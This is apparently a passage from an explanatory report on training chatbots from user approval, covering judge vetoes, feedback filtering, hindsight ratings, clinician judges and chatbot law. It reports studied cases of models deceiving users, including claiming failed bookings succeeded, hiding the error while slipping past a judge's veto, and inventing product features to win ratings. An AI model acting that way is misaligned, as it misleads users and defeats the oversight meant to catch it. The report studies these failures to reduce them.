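The vetoes failed differently in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that remained. For example, a reply that sympathises with an urge to gamble might get past the judge and please the user, so training would make the model slightly more permissive. After several rounds, the model could end up encouraging gambling, because the ratings still reward permissive replies even when the worst examples are removed.

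Without a veto, the model in the booking setting learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With a veto, it stopped lying but instead pleased users by talking them out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, and still never told them about the error. This happened even though the judge could see the failed booking and had explicit instructions to count hiding errors as deception. The new behaviour was arguably worse for a developer, because a customer who decides not to travel may never suspect anything, whereas a customer without a ticket will eventually discover the lie.

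A similar shift could happen with the resignation email. A judge would probably reject "Send it now, you're so brave," but it might pass a reply that calls the decision deeply personal, lists everything the manager did wrong and never mentions rent.

Williams and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's good behaviour by adding general safety data to each round of training. They used two public collections of preference comparisons, one from Anthropic and one called PKU SafeRLHF, and treated the better reply in each pair as a positive example and the worse as a negative one. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. It improved scores on the public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer while it continued to encourage relapses in the therapy setting.

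These results come from a small chatbot and a judge that was already modest in 2024. A current model would be a much better judge and would probably detect when a chatbot was steering a customer away from a booking. But current chatbots are also better at finding replies that satisfy both a user and a judge, so it isn't clear whether the judge or the chatbot gains more. Real users' preferences are weaker, so a veto might also be enough to counter them.

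### Meta's attempt to clean its data

Meta's work on heart reactions includes a rare account of a company filtering real user feedback for safety. Han and colleagues noticed that P[Love], their model for predicting hearts, sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the model had learned to score refusals low. The team used a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but saw only marginal improvements.

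The team then gave up on major filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and kept even the adversarial examples. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem when they trained the chatbot. The safety reward mattered because the team generally found that scores for safety and for hearts moved in opposite directions, while hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together.

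The filter probably did so little because the remaining examples carried the same bias. P[Love] had also learned from hundreds of thousands of ordinary replies that people like a cheerful, encouraging tone, which refusals rarely have. Filtering out distressed conversations could fail for the same reason, since a reward model trained only on conversations with happy users can still learn that people like agreement.

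This is only indirect evidence, because Meta was looking for unsafe requests, not distress. The team also published no figures for the improvement, and it described the classifier as lightweight, so a better filter might have done more.

### Learning which users to trust

Researchers at Meta had already studied the related problem of people who deliberately give bad feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls" to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, and in most tests half the users were trolls.

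The researchers looked for the trolls by training models on part of the data and using them to predict the labels in the rest. They treated a label that disagreed with the prediction as suspicious, and a user with many such labels as even more suspicious. The table gives the final classifier's error rate for three groups of users. "Gaslight" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and always label them safe.

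| Method | Helpers only | Half are trolls who flip most labels | Half are gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all data | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score each label partly by the user's other labels | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

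Looking at a user's whole record helped a great deal with ordinary trolls. It also identified low-quality messages in real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot better than looking at each message alone. But with gaslight trolls, the classifier did worse with every filter in the table than with all the data.

Someone in a crisis who approves of a subtly harmful reply isn't trolling, but their ratings look much more like the gaslight trolls' labels than like those of someone who flips labels everywhere. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages to contradict the trolls' labels. Filters could fail in the same way if almost everyone who receives a comforting but harmful reply gives it a thumbs up. A user's record may not help either, because the person who wants to resign may have given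 hundreds of sensible ratings for recipes and spreadsheets, and would look trustworthy.

The error rate fell to 5% when the trolls were identified perfectly. Removing bad feedback can therefore work very well, but a company needs an independent way to identify it, such as a distress classifier or a judge, because disagreement with the rest of the data isn't enough.

Newer methods for paid annotators have the same difficulty. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their choices fit those of others who judged the same replies, then give a comparison more weight when reliable annotators agree about it. With five equally reliable annotators, the measure of agreement is 1 for a 5 to 0 vote and about 0.03 for a 3 to 2 vote. Even with a 3 to 2 vote, the comparison keeps at least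 half of the maximum weight, so the method discounts doubtful evidence without discarding it.

This method suits a project that can pay five people to read every pair. In an ordinary chat, only the person in distress rates the reply. Pooling ratings across users wouldn't solve the problem, because if most distressed users like validation, the method would treat their agreement as a reliable consensus.

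*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes another common approach, which gives each rater a parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying quality of the replies. A company that gave distressed users a low value would be treating their ratings as random noise, but a steady preference for validation isn't random. In the Bradley-Terry formula, such a parameter, k, multiplies the gap in quality between the two replies. If distressed users prefer the validating reply 73% of the time, k × gap must be about 1. Lowering k from 1 to 0.25 therefore raises the estimated gap from 1 to 4, because only a large difference in quality could produce such a clear preference among careless raters. Unless calmer people have rated similar replies, giving distressed users a low k would make validation look better.

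Theoretical guarantees also depend on how common the bad ratings are. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses a learner that gives less weight to uncertain comparisons and is designed to avoid very bad outcomes as well as a poor average. The paper proves a limit on the learner's total loss compared with the best possible behaviour. One part of the limit grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, and another in proportion to the number of reversed comparisons.

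If an attacker reverses 100 labels and stops, the loss per comparison shrinks towards zero as more data arrives. But if one in 300 labels is always wrong, the number of wrong labels grows with the data, and the guarantee never rules out some lasting loss per comparison. Distressed users are more like the second case, since there will be some every day. The proof also relies on simplifying assumptions, including a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, so it gives little indication of how large the loss would be for a real chatbot.

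### Objections to discounting

The most serious objection is that people in distress are often right about what they dislike. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a pasted list of phone numbers may give the reply a thumbs down because it felt dismissive. If the company drops that rating, it loses evidence from the people who know best how such a reply feels. A chatbot trained only on the preferences of calm users and annotators could become colder with people in crisis, and the training data would not include their complaints.

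A company could answer part of this objection by giving these ratings less weight instead of none, and by sending conversations with a thumbs down to trained reviewers. It could also let a judge overrule a thumbs up for a harmful reply but leave other ratings alone, so that a user's complaint about a scripted answer would still count. But a thumbs down for a candid reply the user needed to hear would also count, and someone has to read the conversation to tell it from a justified complaint.

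Others may object that a company should not infer its users' mental state. A label such as "in acute distress" is sensitive even if it's wrong, and people might be less open if they knew that a chatbot company kept such labels. This is a good reason to limit what the company stores. It could compute the label during training, use it to weight the rating and then delete it, without attaching it to anyone's account. Companies that screen conversations for suicide risk already make similar inferences, so discounting might not require much new intrusion. But a company could later use the same label for advertising or to decide who sees a subscription offer, and outsiders can't easily check a promise not to do so.

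Some may also object on principle that people don't lose the right to judge advice because they are upset. Discounting their ratings is easier to defend if the company is clear that it still leaves the decision about the email to the person, and only declines to use their rating to decide how to treat millions of others.

Finally, discounting these ratings could lose information that no automated judge would supply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints and corrections from real chats and asked models to improve the replies with and without this feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without it.

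A stronger model then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the fault the user had pointed out. It picked the corrected version only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, so it often picked a reply that still had the fault.

User feedback can look useless if the evaluator doesn't know what the user wanted, which may explain some of the disappointing results in earlier work. Liu and colleagues compared replies rewritten in response to a complaint with replies written from scratch. An automatic scorer preferred the rewritten replies 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint and 48% of the time when it was.

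The 34% figure is uncertain because it depends on another automated check of whether the problem had been fixed, and that check agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real chats. On artificial errors, where the check was much more reliable, the judge still chose the wrong version or a tie in 45% of such cases for the large model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded praise from their experiments, so their results support keeping complaints and corrections but don't show that a thumbs up is informative. They also kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which leaves out much of what a person in distress might say. Still, a company can learn more from a written correction than from a click. If the user who wants to resign writes "I've already told you I can't sleep, stop suggesting it", the company learns what was wrong with the reply, whereas a thumbs down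 alone could mean the same thing or that the user didn't want to hear about rent.

The findings are also a reason not to rely too heavily on a judge's veto. In a further test, one model judged 88% of comparisons correctly when it could fix the underlying error without help, but only 72% when it had needed the user's feedback. If a company uses similar models to write and judge replies, the judge will tend to miss the same faults as the chatbot, and a user's complaint may be the only sign that something is wrong.

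## Replacing immediate approval as the target

Discounting or filtering feedback still starts with the user's click. A company can instead ask for a rating after the consequences of a reply are known, have someone else judge the reply, or count the user's approval only if the reply meets other conditions.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since its promise

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April 2025, it wrote that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025 it added that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not explain how. OpenAI did not define long-term satisfaction in either statement, or give a time span or a weight. The only longer-term measure in the August post is how often people return.

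Satisfaction is difficult to measure later. If someone has 40 conversations in a month and then reports being content, the answer doesn't show which replies helped. Late surveys also miss users who don't respond, which can bias the results. Suppose 1,000 users follow a chatbot's advice to confront a relative and 100 of them regret it badly. If 20% of the satisfied users answer a survey a month later but only 5% of those with regrets do, the company gets 180 good reports and 5 bad ones. It would estimate a failure rate of under 3%, when the true rate is 10%.

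### Showing the outcome before asking for the rating

A thumbs up for the cheering reply about the resignation is partly a forecast. The user expects that resigning will turn out well, and the reply itself has made them more optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to remove this influence by simulating what happens next and asking for the rating afterwards. They compare two quantities:

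- **Foresight value:** how good the user expects the outcome to be, given what they believe after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value:** how good the outcome is when a separate model predicts it without relying on what the chatbot told the user.

False promises can raise the foresight value, but a chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by helping the user act better.

The researchers tested this mainly on shopping advice. A simulated customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. The customer then bought one or none. In one version of the training, the customer compared two chatbots' service straight away, and in the other, only after learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained small Llama models on each kind of comparison.

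Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but pushed the real value of their choices below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training it on ratings given with hindsight raised both. In a later experiment, 200 people shopped with the help of one model or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
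|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a company that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have given the company no reason to choose the honest one.

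Training with hindsight taught the model to tell the truth about televisions but evidently did little to reduce its sycophancy on other subjects. On a public sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%.

Shopping is also an easy case, because a table of product features shows whether the chatbot told the truth. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough where consequences unfold in stages. For the resignation email, a simulation would have to predict whether the user finds work before the rent is due. But a developer can run the simulation many times, which is an advantage over waiting for the real outcome. A real user who resigns recklessly and happens to get a better job the next week would praise the reply that encouraged them. Running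 50 simulated resignations would show how often users get that lucky.

### Users who still believe it later

A delayed rating corrects an error only if the user discovers it. Suppose 80% of users immediately approve of replies that confirm a false belief, and 60% immediately approve of candid ones. If approval of the candid replies stays the same, more than a quarter of those who liked the confirming replies would have to change their minds for the candid replies to score higher in a later survey. That many users may well change their minds about a bad purchase, but they are much less likely to do so about a delusion.

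The Claude ratings also suggest that asking people later would probably capture the regret of users who had sent a message they disowned, but do little for those who still held a false belief.

Simulation doesn't automatically solve this. If a model plays a user who is convinced that colleagues are watching them, and stays in character, the simulated user will still approve in hindsight of a reply that confirmed the belief. The predicted outcome may also be wrong, because the simulator has no equivalent of the product table. Its only information about the colleagues is the user's account, which 50 earlier validating replies may have shaped. Hiding the latest reply from the simulator doesn't remove that influence.

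A developer could instead give the simulated consequences to a separate evaluator. An evaluator who reads that the user stopped sleeping, spent their savings on cameras and broke off contact with a sister can mark the reply down even if the user never changes their mind. But this makes the evaluator's judgment the target in place of the user's satisfaction.

### Clinicians as judges

A clinician reading a conversation is not comforted by the chatbot's reply and is trained to recognise delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to that October's GPT-5 update, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models' replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it used to teach the model and track its performance.

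The table gives results from clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o, and from an automated grader, which compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Replies that complied in August, according to the grader | Replies that complied in October, according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
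| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

The improvement looks real, but its size depends on the judge. In the first row, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8% by the grader's figures, a cut of almost 90%. The clinicians found a cut of about 40%. The two comparisons start from different models, so they needn't match. Still, a model trained on a set of guides will tend to do well with a grader that applies the same guides, so the clinicians' figures are safer to rely on. All of these conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

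Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. How far that exceeds chance depends on how often they judged a reply undesirable. If they did so half the time, random answers would agree on 50% of replies, and the real figure would be a moderate improvement. If they did so a fifth of the time, random answers would agree on 68%, and 71% would be barely better. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". A reward model trained on such labels would learn what clinicians think on average, even in cases where they are split.

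Clinicians can also be wrong in ways that a user would notice. They see the transcript but not what happened afterwards. They may favour caution, since missing a suicidal patient is a much worse professional error than making an unnecessary referral, but the user is the one left with another list of phone numbers. Their overall impressions can be misleading too. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 expert evaluations of answers to real patients' questions. The experts often rated language models' answers higher in quality than those of online human therapists, but frequently flagged the models' answers for problems such as unauthorised medical advice. A developer who asks experts only which reply is better could therefore reward a well-written but unsafe one.

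OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports 50% better performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% better in those about harming others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 20% safe replies to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The update also lets ChatGPT carry short notes about serious risks from one conversation to another for a limited time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without these notes. User approval is a sensible check here on whether a safety measure has made the product worse.

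Outside testers have also found progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from various companies. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but sometimes still responded poorly to less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

An obvious crisis is also where a validating reply is easiest to recognise as wrong. The user who wants to resign isn't suicidal or deluded, and a test built around emergencies would probably miss the harm in cheering them on. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test meant to fill this gap, developed with help from more than 80 licensed experts. The test includes everyday stress and difficult relationships, and covers practical judgment and respect for people's agency as well as safety.

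No group of clinicians could read all the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the billion weekly users it now reports, that would be about 1.5 million people. Companies therefore need automated judges that agree with experts. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, a majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases. That is decent, but the remaining sixth matters if a model trains against the judge for thousands of steps, because training reinforces the replies that the judge overrates.

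### Reward models tested on counselling

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested whether existing reward models can recognise good counselling. They used 118 real and synthetic cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which clients learn to examine their own thoughts. Each case had six sessions. At each point, the reward model had to prefer the counsellor's original reply to one that a language model had written with a subtle flaw. The flaws came from research on therapy clients' complaints, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

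Of 16 reward models, the one that did best against a single flawed reply chose the counsellor's reply 86% of the time, but only 67% of the time against four flawed replies. Another model scored 73% against four. Zhou and colleagues see the drop as a sign that simple comparisons overstate how well reward models work. Part of the drop is expected, though, because each added reply is another chance to make a mistake. A model that is right 86% of the time and makes independent errors would beat all four flawed replies only about 56% of the time, which is lower than the 67% observed.

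More worryingly, reward models were worst at detecting harms that build up, such as increased problems after therapy or a loss of motivation. Unsound validation is one of these harms, because each reply can look kind while the replies together make things worse. The models were best at detecting a therapist's open misbehaviour, such as judging or devaluing the client.

Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. This is much higher agreement than OpenAI's clinicians reached, probably because the researchers had deliberately put a flaw in one reply of each pair. Another weakness of the test is that the good replies came from people or a separate synthetic dataset while other language models wrote the bad ones, so a reward model could gain or lose points by favouring one writing style.

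Supplying the automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, with relevant passages on therapy raised its accuracy against four flawed replies from 63% to 66%, but asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 58%. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may not have the same problem.

### Votes from an online support community

Clinicians are expensive, but members of some online communities already rate supportive replies for free. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community where people in crisis ask for help and other members vote on the replies. They first trained the model to imitate popular comments, then used 4,390 pairs to teach it to prefer a highly rated comment to a poorly rated one or to its own earlier attempt.

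Votes on comments have two advantages over a thumbs up. They come from several people, most of whom are not the person in distress, and those people can compare each comment with others on the same post.

Paid raters scored the replies from 1 to 5. After training on votes, the model got 4.36 for empathy and 4.47 for safety, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for the original Reddit comments. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, scored about the same as the trained one. It's unclear how much the votes helped, because the raters didn't see replies from the model before this training, and it may already have written more polished replies than most Reddit users. On another test, the trained model gave unsolicited medical advice more often than GPT-4, at a rate of 0.10 compared with 0.01, according to an automated judge.

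Kim and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect popularity, or what feels good to bystanders, more than what helps the person who asked. Someone scrolling past may upvote "You're so strong, you've got this" because it is pleasant to read. The researchers also removed comments by the original poster, which is normal when cleaning such data but discards remarks like "thank you, I've called my brother". The raters were also bystanders, and the study didn't follow anyone in distress.

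The choice of community matters as much as the training method. r/SuicideWatch has strong moderation and norms against judgmental replies. The same training on a forum whose members encourage each other's conspiracy theories would teach the model to encourage them too. This is partly why the researchers intend their model to help volunteers write replies rather than talk to people in crisis on its own.

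### Counting approval only above a threshold

A company could use both users' and experts' judgments by ignoring approval until a reply passes a minimum score for helpfulness or safety. The helpfulness threshold that Meta's team proposed could let the cheering reply about the resignation through, so the table shows a safety threshold instead. It uses the earlier weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for approval, but counts approval only if the safety score is at least 0.5. It also adds a third reply, which is just as enthusiastic but includes the words "as long as you've thought it through".

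| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Does approval count? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheering | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No | 0.47 |
| Cheering with a brief caution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.77 |
| Questioning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.69 |

The threshold excludes the original cheering reply, which would have scored 0.74 without it. But the reply that barely passes now has the highest total. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would exclude that one too, and training would then favor wording that scores 0.6. A threshold protects the user only if the safety score measures whether the reply encourages a bad decision, and Meta's safety model probably didn't measure that.

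The chance that the scorer misses a harmful reply also grows with the number of harmful replies a model generates. If the scorer wrongly passes 5% of them and the model generates 16, the chance that at least one passes is about 56%, assuming independent errors. Selecting for high approval would then pick that reply.

Some developers may prefer to limit the average rate of harm, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of all replies are harmful. This would protect a small group poorly. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user, a model could harm all of these users and stay well under the limit. Developers would have to apply the limit separately to conversations with vulnerable users, which brings back the problem of identifying them.

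A stricter design would use approval only to break ties. If two replies score within, say, 0.05 of each other on everything else, the one users like better ranks higher. Without approval, the first and third replies in the table score 0.47 and 0.63, so approval would not affect which of them ranks higher. It could still affect the ranking of two equally careful replies, one stiff and one kind, and users are well placed to judge that difference.

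### Blocking a launch

A threshold can also apply to a whole model. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems regardless of A/B test results. That October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

A separate test has a large statistical advantage over an A/B test because the developer can fill it with the conversations that matter. But it still needs many conversations. If two models each give sycophantic replies in about 5% of 1,000 test conversations, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points. To detect a rise of one point, the developer would need about 3,600 conversations for each model, which is easy with simulated users but would be expensive with clinicians.

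A test only blocks a launch if the company has decided in advance what counts as failure. OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-5.6 Sol despite its poor results in the self-harm simulations, but a company under commercial pressure can make the same kind of exception for a worse reason. A fixed limit would remove this discretion, but a quirk in one test would then sometimes hold back a model that is safer overall.

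### What the law restricts

A company that adopts these measures voluntarily can also drop them. The law could require them, but the best-known American statutes on companion chatbots regulate other things.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they aren't. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

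Neither law limits what a company may train for. An operator could reward its chatbot for longer conversations and more return visits and still comply with both laws by adding a crisis protocol and the required notices. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

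Most later proposals have followed the same approach. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that legislators in nearly every state have introduced hundreds of chatbot bills within two years, and that most focus on transparency or disclosure rather than manipulative design. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told her that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this doesn't change how they respond. If so, a reminder every three hours will do little for someone attached to a companion they already know is software. Crisis protocols are more useful, but they start only once the user shows signs of a crisis.

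Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) notes that some states were already limiting the kinds of bonds a chatbot can encourage. In the European Union, the AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company that trains on engagement could in principle break it without meaning to manipulate anyone. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely, which is difficult because the evidence on heavy use is mixed.

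Legislators could ban particular outputs, such as guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye, or ban the use of engagement metrics as a training reward. Anyone with an account can check for banned outputs, but checking for banned rewards would require access to training records. Even if engagement metrics were banned as a reward, a company could pick the version with the highest retention in an A/B test or set its staff a target for daily users.

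### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts and regulators have begun to ask about engagement, but so far there are mostly allegations, such as Kentucky's against Character.AI, and requests for documents, such as the 42-state subpoena to OpenAI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. These orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

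Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her son's death progressed further than most. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the design had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

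In a statement on the consolidated California cases against it, OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out much of the context, and says that it keeps improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress. Plaintiffs who blame engagement metrics would need to show that the company used a metric to train or select the model, that this made the model more validating, and that the validation contributed to what happened to a particular person. Reward weights, A/B results and internal messages could settle the first two points, and a court can order a company to hand them over. The third is much harder to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with a more candid chatbot.
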